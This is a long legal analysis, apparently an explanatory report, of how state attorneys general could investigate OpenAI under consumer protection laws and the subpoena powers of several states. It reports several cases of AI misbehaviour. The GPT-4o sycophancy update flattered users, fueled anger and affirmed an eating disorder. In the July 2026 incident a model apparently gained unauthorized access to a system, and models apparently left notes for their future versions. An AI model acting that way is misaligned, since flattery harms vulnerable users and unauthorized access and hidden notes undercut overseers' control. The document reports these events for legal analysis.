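California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", along with misleading advertising, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17200*. Each of the three adjectives supports a separate claim. Under "unlawful", a violation of almost any other law also violates this one. "Fraudulent" requires only that the public is likely to be deceived, which is a much looser standard than ordinary fraud. California courts have not agreed on one test for "unfair" in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the company's reasons, some look for a link to a policy in an existing law, and others use the federal test.

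*California’s Unfair Competition Law (UCL)*, by the law firm Akin, notes that the law can be enforced without direct financial harm. This is true for public prosecutors such as Attorney General Rob Bonta, but since voters changed the law in 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property.

The state's False Advertising Law, which begins at section 17500 of the same code, prohibits untrue or misleading statements made to sell goods or services. The state must show that the company knew its statement was misleading, or would have known with reasonable care.

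Colorado's Consumer Protection Act lists many specific deceptive practices, such as making false claims about what a product does and concealing known facts to win a sale. In 2019 legislators added a general ban on unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, but it applies only when a company acts knowingly or recklessly. Colorado would therefore need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew before a release, which gives it the most to gain from internal emails and test results.

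| Law | Conduct it covers | State of mind the attorney general must prove | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Executive Law 63(12) | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality | None for fraud | Attorney general |
| New York section 349, deception | Deceptive practices aimed at consumers | None | Attorney general and injured people |
| New York section 349, unfairness and abuse | Unfair or abusive practices from 17 February 2026 | None | Attorney general only |
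| New York section 350 | False advertising | None | Attorney general and injured people |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | None of its own | Public prosecutors and people who lost money or property |
| California False Advertising Law | Untrue or misleading sales claims | Knew or should have known | Public prosecutors and people who lost money or property |
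| Colorado Consumer Protection Act | Listed deceptive practices and a general ban | Usually knowledge or recklessness | Attorney general, district attorneys and injured people |

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy is the least familiar subject on the Journal's list. The best-documented example is an update that OpenAI released and withdrew within a week in April 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, so a state could begin with facts the company has already conceded.

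The update changed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

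OpenAI's pre-release checks did not catch the problem. Automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the required pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favorable results and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

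The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about a day later.

OpenAI itself said that, besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example first reported by Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

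#### The case that the update was unfair

The Innovation Attorney argues that a company may have committed an unfair practice if it designed a product to win approval at the expense of accuracy, knew of the conflict and did not test adequately. The facts fit parts of the federal test quite well. OpenAI linked the approval-seeking behavior to concerns about mental health and risky conduct. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, so even a very low rate of harm could have affected many people.

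Users also had little chance to avoid the problem. OpenAI did not announce the change in advance, and it later acknowledged that it had not included enough detail in its release notes. Users could have told ChatGPT to be more critical, but only if they had noticed that its praise was unearned, which is hard for someone in a delusional state.

OpenAI would answer that people liked the update and that this counts as a benefit. I doubt a judge would give this much weight, because people's enjoyment of flattery is part of how it harms them.

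The blog's claim that OpenAI knew of the conflict goes further than the evidence. OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk and had heard a vague warning from testers, but it has not said that anyone knew this version was sycophantic before its release. Whether anyone knew could decide the case in Colorado.

Proof of injury is the weakest part of the unfairness claim. The update lasted only a few days, the eating-disorder example came from someone who was pretending, and distress alone doesn't usually count as injury. A state would want complaints and conversation records from those days to show that real people suffered physical or financial harm.

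New York also probably can't apply its ban on unfair and abusive practices to the April update, because the ban took effect almost ten months after OpenAI withdrew the update and courts normally apply a new law only to later conduct. The Innovation Attorney reports that OpenAI retired several versions of GPT-4o in February 2026, so that model was mostly available before the law took effect. New York would have to argue that the April update was deceptive, or use it as background to a claim about something more recent. California and Colorado already had bans on unfair practices in 2025.

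#### The case that the update was deceptive

To prove deception, a state must show a misleading statement or omission. The obvious candidate is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy at the time of the update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on sycophancy and that the update clearly went against it.

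The reply that no specific promise existed is strongest for the Model Spec, which states OpenAI's goals and which few ordinary customers have read. A company that sincerely states a goal and then misses it has not necessarily misled anybody. Adler's criticism even helps OpenAI a little, because he described a model whose goals differed from those the company wanted, which suggests that the stated goal was sincere.

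The claim seems stronger if it is based on an omission. A person who asks for advice reasonably expects an honest attempt at an answer, and in the FTC's view, selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. OpenAI did not tell users about the new reward signal or the testers' doubts. The company could cite its general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but a user who reads that warning expects occasional errors and would not guess that they lean toward what the user already believes.

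A state could also argue that the flattering answers were themselves deceptive statements. If ChatGPT tells a user that a hopeless business plan is brilliant, that statement is plainly misleading. However, deception law mostly concerns what sellers tell people about their products, and this statement is about the user's plan. The argument would also expose the state to free-speech and immunity defenses that OpenAI could raise.

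#### Disclosure and quick reversal

OpenAI can say that it told the public what had happened and quickly fixed the problem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but praised the second as much more in-depth. But both explanations came after the release, so they could not have helped anyone who used the model that weekend.

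New York's Appellate Division also rejected a similar defense in *People v. Wilco Energy Corp.* (2001). Wilco had stopped honoring its fixed prices, then restored them and credited customers after complaints and the start of an investigation. The court held that these corrections did not make the earlier conduct lawful, and that the state did not have to prove intent to defraud.

The comparison is imperfect because Wilco's customers had contracts with a price in them, while OpenAI's users had no comparable promise about flattery. OpenAI also acted within days, when no state was known to be investigating the update. Its speed would probably not defeat a valid claim, but it would reduce the injury a state could prove and weaken the argument for a court order.

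#### What OpenAI promised afterwards

On its own, the April update looks like a weak deception case and a possible but difficult unfairness case. It may be more useful to the states when considered together with the commitments OpenAI made afterward. In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI made specific commitments of a kind the Model Spec lacked. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, hold back a launch over behavior problems even when user tests looked good, and explain known limitations with each update.

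If OpenAI later released models without doing these things, a state could argue that the company had misled the public about safety. New York's definition of fraud includes a "false promise", and the FTC lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices. OpenAI might respond that a plan for internal testing is not a service it sold, and that it changed its methods as it learned more.

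The same account would make it difficult for OpenAI to claim ignorance in a later case, because from that date the company knew that rewarding users' approval could make a model sycophantic and that its usual tests could miss it. That would help Colorado show recklessness and California show that OpenAI should have known. Public information doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its commitments, but the material reportedly requested on its models and company policies could show whether it did.

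### The other subjects of the subpoena

**Advertising** could mean the ads that OpenAI runs to sell ChatGPT, the ads it shows to users, or both. For OpenAI's own marketing, the law distinguishes boasts from factual claims. "The most helpful assistant" would probably pass as puffery, but a state can check a claim that ChatGPT gives reliable medical information, and that claim is presumably material because it concerns health. States can check safety claims too. If OpenAI advertises that it protects teenagers by estimating users' ages, its own data on how often the software misclassifies children as adults become important evidence. The main risk with ads inside ChatGPT is that users mistake paid promotion for neutral advice.

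Claims about **engagement and retention** would mostly allege unfairness, because a company can make a product hard to put down without deceiving anyone. A state would have to distinguish harmful features from merely popular ones, since people also return to products that are useful. Investigators could start with OpenAI's published accounts, which list "usage patterns" among the things it measures when it tests a new model on a small group of users. In its first post on the update, OpenAI also said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. If internal records showed that it kept choosing models for the time people spent with them, that statement could support a deception claim as well.

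**Health data** is the easiest subject to fit into existing law. A company that promises to keep health information private and then uses it another way has made a false statement about something customers care about. Without a broken promise, a state would have to argue unfairness, and courts have not fully settled whether exposing sensitive information is a substantial injury by itself. In the FTC's case against Kochava, a company that sells location data, a federal judge dismissed the first complaint in 2023 for failing to show enough likely harm, then allowed an expanded version to proceed in 2024. Colorado has a more direct route because its privacy act generally requires consent before a company processes health data, and the state treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice.

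Courts read a company's claims differently when they are aimed at minors. The FTC has long held that children are less able to spot exaggeration, and a warning that an adult would understand may be useless to a 13-year-old. OpenAI could argue that it aims ChatGPT at the general public, so the ordinary adult standard should apply. That argument is weaker for features and messages designed for teenagers or their parents. Age also matters in deciding whether a practice is unfair, because a child is less able to recognize and avoid a harmful conversation.

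Older people get similar treatment under the deception test if a company targets them. New York also has a separate section on consumer fraud against elderly people, which adds a further civil penalty, according to the New York State Senate's *Protection From Unfair, Deceptive, or Abusive Acts and Practices* (2026). A state would need to show more than that some ChatGPT users are old. Its case would be much stronger with evidence that OpenAI marketed to retired people or knew that the chatbot was reinforcing confusion in users with dementia.

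The requests about deep learning models and company policies would help a state prove the other claims by showing how OpenAI trained a model, what its tests found and who approved the release. These requests don't correspond to any separate offense.

### Laws on chatbots and children's data

States can more easily prove a violation of a statute with more specific duties, because they have to show only that OpenAI did not do what the law required. The main federal example is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which state attorneys general can enforce in federal court. An online service aimed at children under 13, or one that knows a user is under 13, must get a parent's consent before it collects the child's personal information.

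New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, gives some protection to everyone under 18. It applies to services aimed at minors and to those that know a particular user is a minor. OpenAI's age-estimating software could therefore increase its legal duties, because the company may find it harder to deny knowing a user's age once the software has estimated it. Since October 2025, Colorado's amended privacy act has required consent before a company uses design features that significantly extend a minor's time on a service. This provision addresses engagement, one of the subpoena's subjects, more directly than the general statutes do.

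New York and California also have laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly during long conversations that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in effect since January 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention procedure, along with reminders to take breaks for users the operator knows are minors.

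OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot under the New York and California laws. Both laws exclude some tools built for business or technical work, and many people use ChatGPT only for such work. But ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and talk to people about their feelings, which is close to what legislators meant to regulate. If a court decided that the laws cover ChatGPT, New York could treat repeated violations as "illegality" under section 63(12), and California could treat them as "unlawful" under its Unfair Competition Law.

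## What an investigative subpoena can demand

Most of the evidence for these claims is in OpenAI's own files. An outsider can't look up how often the company's software mistakes a child for an adult, or what its staff knew about a model's tendency to flatter users before releasing it. A state that sues can get such records through discovery, the exchange of evidence in a civil lawsuit, but an investigative subpoena lets it get them before suing. Each legislature wrote this power differently, so New York, California and Colorado can't all demand the same things from OpenAI on the same grounds.

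### New York's subpoena power

New York's subpoena power comes from the same laws it would use to sue. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law, as published by the New York State Senate, authorizes the attorney general to "take proof", determine the facts and issue subpoenas "in connection with" an application to a court. Section 349 of the General Business Law has a nearly identical clause for a proposed case about deceptive practices. James could have relied on either law or both in June.

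New York judges have not limited the first clause to cases where the attorney general is already going to court, though a strict reading might. In one ruling, published on Leagle, the attorney general had subpoenaed sellers of magazine subscriptions after consumers and publishers complained about the sellers' renewal notices. The appeals court held that both laws gave the attorney general broad enough authority to issue the subpoenas.

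Neither clause sets a minimum level of suspicion. New York's attorney general needs only some factual basis for the inquiry and a reasonable connection between the inquiry and the documents requested, which is a lower standard than the probable cause police need for a search warrant. Complaints or news reports usually provide enough of a factual basis.

Both laws use the procedures in the Civil Practice Law and Rules, the state's code for civil cases, which lets the attorney general issue a subpoena without a judge's signature. The subpoena can demand documents, sworn testimony or both. Section 63 also lets the attorney general prosecute anyone who commits perjury during an investigation.

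New York's power to demand written answers is less clear. Neither section 63(12) nor section 349 mentions them, whereas the state's franchise law expressly provides for written statements under oath. OpenAI could argue that legislators would have mentioned written answers in the other two sections if they had meant to allow them. The state would reply that "take proof" is broad enough to include them. Even if OpenAI won, it might not gain much, since the state could summon an employee and ask the same questions in person.

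New York has a harsher investigative power that it probably isn't using here. With the governor's approval, the attorney general can inquire into matters of public safety, and anyone who disobeys a subpoena in such an inquiry without reasonable cause commits a misdemeanor. An official who shares information from the inquiry without the governor's or attorney general's direction also commits a misdemeanor, which would be awkward for a group whose members need to share evidence.

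### California and Colorado

On paper, California's power is broader. A 1945 statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 11180*, lets the head of any state department investigate all matters under that department's jurisdiction. The attorney general uses it as head of the state's Department of Justice. The California Attorney General's *Subpoena to Produce Documents* (2010), which a deputy issued to the city of Vernon, shows the usual form. It orders the city's records custodian to deliver documents to an office in Los Angeles by a set time, and to provide originals unless the city has only copies.

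The California statute doesn't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the state's supreme court compared the power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. Local prosecutors face a slightly higher bar, since a district attorney must reasonably believe that someone has violated the Unfair Competition Law before using the same powers, according to *Opinion No. 09-902*, a formal opinion from the California attorney general's office (Harris and Nolan, 2011).

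California also has the clearest authority over different kinds of evidence. *Government Code section 11181* (Public.Law) lets the attorney general demand documents, "tangible things" and testimony, and send interrogatories, which are written questions the recipient must answer. Under *Government Code section 11184* (Public.Law), the state lists the subjects it wants to ask a company about, and the company must produce the people most qualified to testify on them. For example, OpenAI couldn't send a lawyer who had never worked on a model to answer questions about how it trained one. Its witnesses would also have to testify to whatever the company knew or could reasonably find out.

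Colorado must meet the strictest standard of the three. *Colorado Revised Statutes 2024* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) requires the attorney general to have "reasonable cause to believe" that a person has engaged in a deceptive trade practice listed in the state's Consumer Protection Act. The statute required only "cause" until the General Assembly amended it in 2017.

The reasonable cause requirement is slightly circular in a case against OpenAI, because the best evidence of a knowing or reckless violation is in the internal records that Colorado wants. But reasonable cause is far less than proof. OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update, which described testers' doubts before the release, might well be enough. Documents that New York obtained first could also be enough.

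Kelley Drye's *Alaska Can Ask Ya (For Documents)* describes an inquiry into a car dealership that began with an anonymous letter about hidden fees. After an undercover agent saw the same practice, the Alaska attorney general subpoenaed the dealership's records. In September 2025, the state's supreme court upheld the attorney general's authority to demand them.

If Colorado has reasonable cause, it can subpoena documents and witnesses and examine people under oath. It can also "request" a sworn written statement, according to Counsel Stack's *Powers of attorney general and district attorneys* (2026), though the state can ask a court to step in if a company fails to cooperate. The statute also lets the attorney general examine "any property or sample thereof". Legislators presumably had physical goods in mind, but Colorado might cite those words to seek supervised access to a model. OpenAI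 would probably resist, and it is hard to predict how a judge would rule.

Under Colorado law, prosecutors can't use compelled testimony, or information derived from it, in a criminal case against the witness, though they can still prove the same facts from independent evidence. An OpenAI employee worried about criminal charges would therefore have less reason to stay silent.

The table compares these powers with Alabama's, which the state used against OpenAI in August.

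| State | Belief or purpose required | Documents | Written answers | Sworn testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No level of suspicion in the statute; courts expect some factual basis | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| California | Any matter within the department's jurisdiction | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a company's most qualified witnesses |
| Colorado | Reasonable cause to believe in a listed deceptive practice | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes |
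| Alabama | An inquiry into possible violations of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, though the statute describes it only briefly |

### How one subpoena can serve the whole group

New York can collect OpenAI's records under its own authority and share them with the other members, subject to any confidentiality terms it has agreed with the company, so forty states don't each have to demand the same records. OpenAI may prefer this too, because it can negotiate one set of search terms and deadlines.

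Some state laws allow such sharing. California's attorney general can give subpoenaed evidence to prosecutors in other states who are responsible for investigating the same unlawful activity, if they agree to keep it confidential. Agencies from other states can also assist a California investigation, according to a 2007 text of the state's code on Justia. New York's Section 63(12) has no similar clause, so the state's agreements with OpenAI and the other states matter more. OpenAI has a particular reason to want terms that bind Colorado, because the attorney general there can choose to make investigation records public.

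A state can share what it has collected more easily than it can let another state use its subpoena power. In the 2011 opinion, Harris and Nolan considered whether a California district attorney could let a county's lawyers use the district attorney's subpoena power in a consumer case. They concluded that only officers in the district attorney's own department could use it, but that the district attorney could give the county the results. If a California prosecutor can't share the power with a neighboring office, it is hard to see how New York could use California's.

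Other members may therefore still need subpoenas of their own. New York can easily justify a request about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, because the same model serves users everywhere. It would have more trouble justifying a demand for the number of teenage users in Colorado, which Colorado might need to calculate penalties. Only New York can ask a court to enforce its subpoena, so the other states depend on its willingness to go to court. If New York settled early, the other states could keep the documents they already had, as far as the confidentiality terms allowed, but they would need another way to get more.

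New York keeps its subpoena power under section 63(12) after it sues, but Alabama's statute authorizes subpoenas only "before any action is commenced". After suing, Alabama would have to use ordinary discovery for any new demands. A state with a rule like Alabama's therefore has a reason to finish its investigation before filing.

### Reaching a company in another state

Being based in San Francisco doesn't put OpenAI beyond New York's reach. Businesses that sell to a state's residents generally have to answer to that state for those sales, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions throughout the country. Colorado's statute explicitly covers a person "in this state or elsewhere". The U.S. Constitution limits how far a state legislature can extend its officials' reach, requiring a sufficient connection between the company, the state and the subject of the inquiry.

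Who controls the files matters more than where they are stored. If OpenAI can retrieve a document from a server in Texas, New York can normally demand it from OpenAI. Under a Colorado rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Subpoenas--hearings--rules* (2025), a company with records outside the state must either make them available at a convenient place in Colorado or pay the reasonable costs of sending officials to inspect them. Colorado can also ask comparable officials in the other state to inspect the records, so California's lawyers could examine files in San Francisco on Colorado's behalf if they were willing.

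Individuals are harder to reach than the company. OpenAI can send its current employees to testify, but it doesn't control a researcher who left last year. If that researcher lives in California and has no connection to New York, a New York subpoena would normally have no force. The group would have to persuade the researcher to cooperate or ask California to use its own power. This alone could make California a valuable member, since many of the people who built ChatGPT probably live there.

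### Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI

Alabama's subpoena of 20 August 2026 shows how investigators turn these powers into specific demands. It concerns the July incident. Investigators looking into sycophancy or children would ask about different subjects but could use much the same form.

The only statute the document cites is section 8-19-9 of the Alabama Code. According to Counsel Stack's *Discovery of Information* (2026), this section allows subpoenas for "relevant papers, documents, and physical evidence" in an inquiry into possible violations of the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a wider inquiry that also covers possible violations of "other consumer protection laws". Section 8-19-9 wouldn't by itself support a demand that concerned only those other laws.

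The section also doesn't mention written answers, yet four of the sixteen requests call for them. Two ask OpenAI to identify people, one to identify computer systems and accounts, and one to describe its safety measures. The other twelve ask for documents or "materials". OpenAI could object that these four requests go beyond the statute, though the state could seek much of the same information by examining a witness under oath.

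#### How the definitions enlarge a request

The requests take up only two of the document's 17 pages, but the definitions greatly extend what they cover. Request 2 looks simple. It calls for all documents relating to the "July 2026 Intrusion" or the testing that led to it. The Alabama Attorney General gives the important words these meanings:

- **OpenAI** means six named entities, including the nonprofit foundation, together with their employees, officers, agents, board members and affiliates.
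- **Document** means almost anything recorded, including messages and audio. Each draft counts separately, as does a copy on which someone has written a note.
- **Relating to** means relevant to the subject in any way.
- **July 2026 Intrusion** means the events described on two web pages, and any other incident that month in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a system.

A board member's text message complaining about press coverage of the incident would therefore qualify, as would every draft of OpenAI's blog post about the incident. Without the definitions, OpenAI might have searched only the testing team's shared folder and reasonably believed it had finished.

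Alabama also specified the dates of the two web pages, so OpenAI couldn't change the request by editing its post. It may have done this simply because web pages change and a careful lawyer would want to record which version a legal order refers to, though The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* treats it as a clue to how Alabama's lawyers regard the company.

The subpoena also never defines "materials", which six of its requests call for. Request 7 covers all materials about an unreleased model involved in the incident. Taken literally, that could include the model's training data, its code and the trained network itself. Alabama may have wanted only test results and safety assessments, but the wording doesn't limit the request to those.

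#### A narrow request and request 8

Requests 1 and 8 both ask OpenAI to identify people, but they differ greatly in scope. Request 1 covers everyone involved in the July incident or the testing that led to it. The list might be long, but OpenAI could compile it from project records and would know when it was complete.

Request 8 covers every employee, officer and agent who has ever complained or voiced concern about anything "relating to the safety or security of any model testing". With no start date, it reaches back to OpenAI's founding in 2015. It isn't limited to formal complaints, so a doubt raised in a meeting seems to count. Because people who test models raise concerns as part of their job, a literal answer might include most of OpenAI's safety staff. OpenAI would have to give each person's contact details and explain their relationship to the company. Request 9 asks for all documents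 about those concerns.

The wording may still be narrower than it appears, because it refers to the safety of model testing, not the safety of models. An engineer who warned that a test computer had an open internet connection is clearly covered. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off were worried about how the model behaved, so OpenAI could leave them out. Alabama could answer that its definition of "relating to" covers them.

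Investigators have a good reason to want these names, because people who warned about the testing could show what the company knew before the incident and whether managers ignored them. Investigators could have asked more precisely for anyone who objected to this type of test in the year before July 2026. They would have found the most useful witnesses without asking OpenAI to reconstruct a decade of conversations.

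Request 8 could also expose the internal critics it is meant to find, because OpenAI would have to compile a list of them to answer it. The Next Web interprets the request alongside the Iowa-led letter, in which Alabama and fourteen other states asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. But the letter has no legal force, and the subpoena contains no similar instruction. Anyone on the list would have to rely on whistleblower laws, which vary by state and don't protect every kind of complaint.

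Alabama worded request 10 more narrowly, asking for documents "sufficient to ascertain" the harm that the incident caused. OpenAI could satisfy it with a few reliable reports, without searching for every message that mentioned damage. Lawyers often use this wording when they want to establish a fact and don't need to know who discussed it.

#### Deadlines, records and the sworn statement

Alabama sent the subpoena by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco. The company had until 10 a.m. on Monday 14 September, 25 days after the state issued the subpoena, to deliver everything to Montgomery. It was also supposed to hand over any more material it found later.

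OpenAI had to start preserving relevant records at once and tell the state immediately if it lost any. If a document no longer existed, the company had to explain who had destroyed it, when, how and why. These requirements can matter a great deal at a company where staff use chat programs that delete messages automatically.

OpenAI could withhold documents covered by legal privilege, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, but it had to list each one in a privilege log with the date, author, recipients, general subject and reason for withholding it. The state can use the log to challenge a doubtful claim without seeing the advice itself. A safety report doesn't become privileged just because an engineer copied a lawyer when emailing it.

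The instructions allow OpenAI to black out privileged passages but make no similar exception for trade secrets. Documents must otherwise be produced whole, and the subpoena contains no promise to keep commercial information confidential. A company with valuable models would want such a promise in writing before handing over technical files.

Alabama also specified how OpenAI should deliver electronic records. The state asked for dozens of details about each file, including who was blind-copied on an email and when someone last opened a document. Investigators can use these details to test a claim that an executive never saw a warning, although a record that someone opened a file doesn't prove that they read it.

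Finally, Alabama attached an affidavit that the person who supervised the response must sign before a notary. The signer swears that OpenAI searched diligently and completely, withheld nothing except privileged material, and concealed or altered nothing. The signer must also list the people who prepared the response and those who could testify that the documents are authentic. The list gives the state potential witnesses and makes it harder for OpenAI to dispute the documents later. The affidavit also puts a named person at legal risk if the company knowingly gives a false answer. Alabama probably adapted a standard form, because the notary's date line still has "2025" printed on it.

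#### How OpenAI responded

According to The Next Web, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told TechCrunch that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities. This was OpenAI's first public answer, and it didn't commit the company to producing any of the requested records. The report might be informative, but OpenAI would decide what went into it. Alabama had asked for the underlying records so that its own staff could check the company's conclusions.

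On 16 September, two days after the deadline, Alabama's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, told CBS News that her office had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, *Katherine Robertson*, 2026). Robertson had signed the subpoena and was leading the investigation. She was also the Republican nominee for attorney general, which gave her a political reason to sound tough on the company.

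Her remark could mean that OpenAI delivered thousands of pages and held back a few, or that it sent almost nothing. OpenAI might also have missed the deadline with Alabama's consent, since lawyers often agree to deliver large productions in stages. Robertson told CBS that before deciding on further legal action, the state wanted to know what had happened, why, and how the company planned to fix it. No later public account of OpenAI's response to Alabama had emerged by early December.

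### What a subpoena cannot do

A subpoena for documents normally covers only records that already exist. New York could demand records of every sycophancy test that OpenAI has run on ChatGPT, but it couldn't use a document request to make the company run a new one. Written questions go a little further, because OpenAI might have to gather facts from several teams to answer them. The state would still learn only what the company knew. To find out more, it would have to pay for its own experts or get OpenAI's agreement.

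A subpoena also cannot force OpenAI to change its product. If New York found an internal study showing that a ChatGPT feature often reinforced delusions, it could ask OpenAI for a fix, but OpenAI could legally keep the feature running until it agreed to a change or a court ordered one. Under section 63(12), the attorney general must apply to a court for such an order and normally give the company five days' notice. California and Colorado also need a court order to stop a practice or a new release over the company's objections.

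An attorney general can't use a subpoena to impose a penalty or order refunds. OpenAI would have to pay only if it agreed to or a court ordered it to. Responding to a subpoena can still be expensive, since a company may need lawyers to review millions of messages.

Colorado comes closest to an exception because its attorney general can ask a court to stop a company that disobeys a subpoena from selling or advertising until it complies. A judge would have to find reasonable grounds for the order, and would probably hesitate to cut off a service used by so many people over a dispute about documents. The threat could still give Colorado more bargaining power than a state that can ask only for the missing documents.

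OpenAI can change its products or testing during an investigation. It paused some model training after the July incident and said it was strengthening its testing and monitoring, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach*. Alabama's subpoena didn't require these steps, and OpenAI could reverse them without violating it.

A letter from an attorney general has even less force. The Next Web found that six of Alabama's sixteen requests repeat the wording of the Iowa-led letter almost exactly. Both documents cover the notes that OpenAI's models apparently left for future versions of themselves, but in the letter, the states asked the company only to preserve them. If OpenAI had refused to show the notes to anyone, the states couldn't have asked a judge to enforce the letter. Alabama's subpoena ordered the company to hand the notes over, and Alabama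 can go to court if OpenAI refuses without a lawful excuse.

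## How OpenAI can comply with, narrow or contest the subpoena

New York can also go to court if OpenAI refuses to comply with the June subpoena. Before a judge becomes involved, OpenAI can hand over some of the records, negotiate over others, and formally object only to the few requests worth contesting. Neither side has said publicly which of these OpenAI has done.

### Preserving records

OpenAI first has to stop deleting anything relevant. A New York appeals court held in *VOOM HD Holdings v. EchoStar* (2012) that a company must switch off automatic deletion once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and a subpoena from an attorney general is a sign that one may come. The company's lawyers normally tell every employee likely to have relevant files to keep them, an instruction called a "legal hold".

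The most useful evidence to preserve in an inquiry into sycophancy may be the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. If OpenAI still has it, an expert could ask that version and the one before it the same questions and compare the answers. Without it, the states would have to rely on old test results and whatever conversations survive from the few days it was in use.

Conversations are harder to preserve because OpenAI has told users that it will delete them on request, normally within 30 days. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to preserve new logs ended in late September. A state could ask for something similar, and OpenAI would then want the state to accept a sample so that the company could keep deleting the rest.

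### Negotiating scope and producing in stages

The two sides' lawyers usually negotiate whose files the company will search, which search terms it will use, and which years it will cover. The subject "deep learning models", taken literally, includes most of what OpenAI's researchers do. OpenAI might instead offer the training and test records for versions of ChatGPT released since the start of 2025, along with the files of the people who approved each release. New York could accept that and reserve the right to ask for more. Both sides should want the terms in writing, since OpenAI could otherwise be accused of ignoring the original request.

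OpenAI would then produce documents in stages, probably starting with written policies and organization charts because they are easy to find. Emails and chat messages take longer because lawyers have to review them. Staged production is normal, but it lets a company look cooperative for months while delivering little of value. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it alleged that the company had answered the state's own subpoenas largely with public material. A state can guard against this by naming the documents it wants first and setting a date for each batch.

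OpenAI also has to consider that people suing it privately can ask for copies of whatever it gives the states. Judges often agree because the company has already collected the records. Handing over an extra year of emails could therefore cost OpenAI much more than reviewing them.

### Privileged documents and trade secrets

OpenAI can withhold confidential legal advice and material that its lawyers prepared for expected litigation. Attorney-client privilege protects what people told their lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer told OpenAI's lawyers that a test had failed, the company could withhold the memo of that conversation but would still have to produce the test result.

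Sharing a privileged internal investigation to show good faith would be risky for OpenAI, because most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to the government can't then withhold it from private plaintiffs. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled this way in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even though the company in that case had a confidentiality agreement with prosecutors.

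Trade secrets get less protection, and a company usually can't refuse a subpoena just because a document is commercially valuable, but it can ask for limits on who sees it. California makes it a misdemeanor, with some exceptions, for an officer to reveal private business information obtained through its investigative subpoenas. New York's public-records law exempts trade secrets, but any confidentiality agreement would also have to cover the other states that receive the files. OpenAI could offer to let investigators inspect the most sensitive material, such as training code, on a computer at its office without giving them a copy.

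### Asking a court to quash the subpoena

If negotiation fails, OpenAI can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. New York's rules require it to first ask the attorney general, Letitia James, to change the subpoena. If she refuses, OpenAI can file a motion to quash in the state's supreme court, which is a trial court despite its name.

OpenAI could also refuse to produce the records and wait for New York to file a motion to compel. The initial refusal would cost it little, because New York's procedural code allows up to $50 in costs and a penalty of up to $50, though the state could also recover any damages it can prove. Waiting is riskier in states that set a deadline for objections. Tennessee allows only ten days, and its attorney general argued that TikTok had to comply with a demand because it had missed that deadline.

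#### The test that courts apply

Most courts judge an agency's demand for information by the test in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order that required salt producers to report on their compliance with an earlier ruling. The Court held that a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand isn't too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. It added that an agency may investigate out of "official curiosity", but may not make a demand so sweeping that it has little to do with the matter under inquiry. California's supreme court adopted the same three conditions in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961).

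New York's leading case is even less favorable to companies. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), brewers objected to subpoenas from the attorney general, who was investigating how they distributed beer. The state's highest court held that a judge should quash a subpoena only if it obviously can't uncover anything legitimate, or if the information requested is "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry". The attorney general therefore needs little evidence to start an inquiry.

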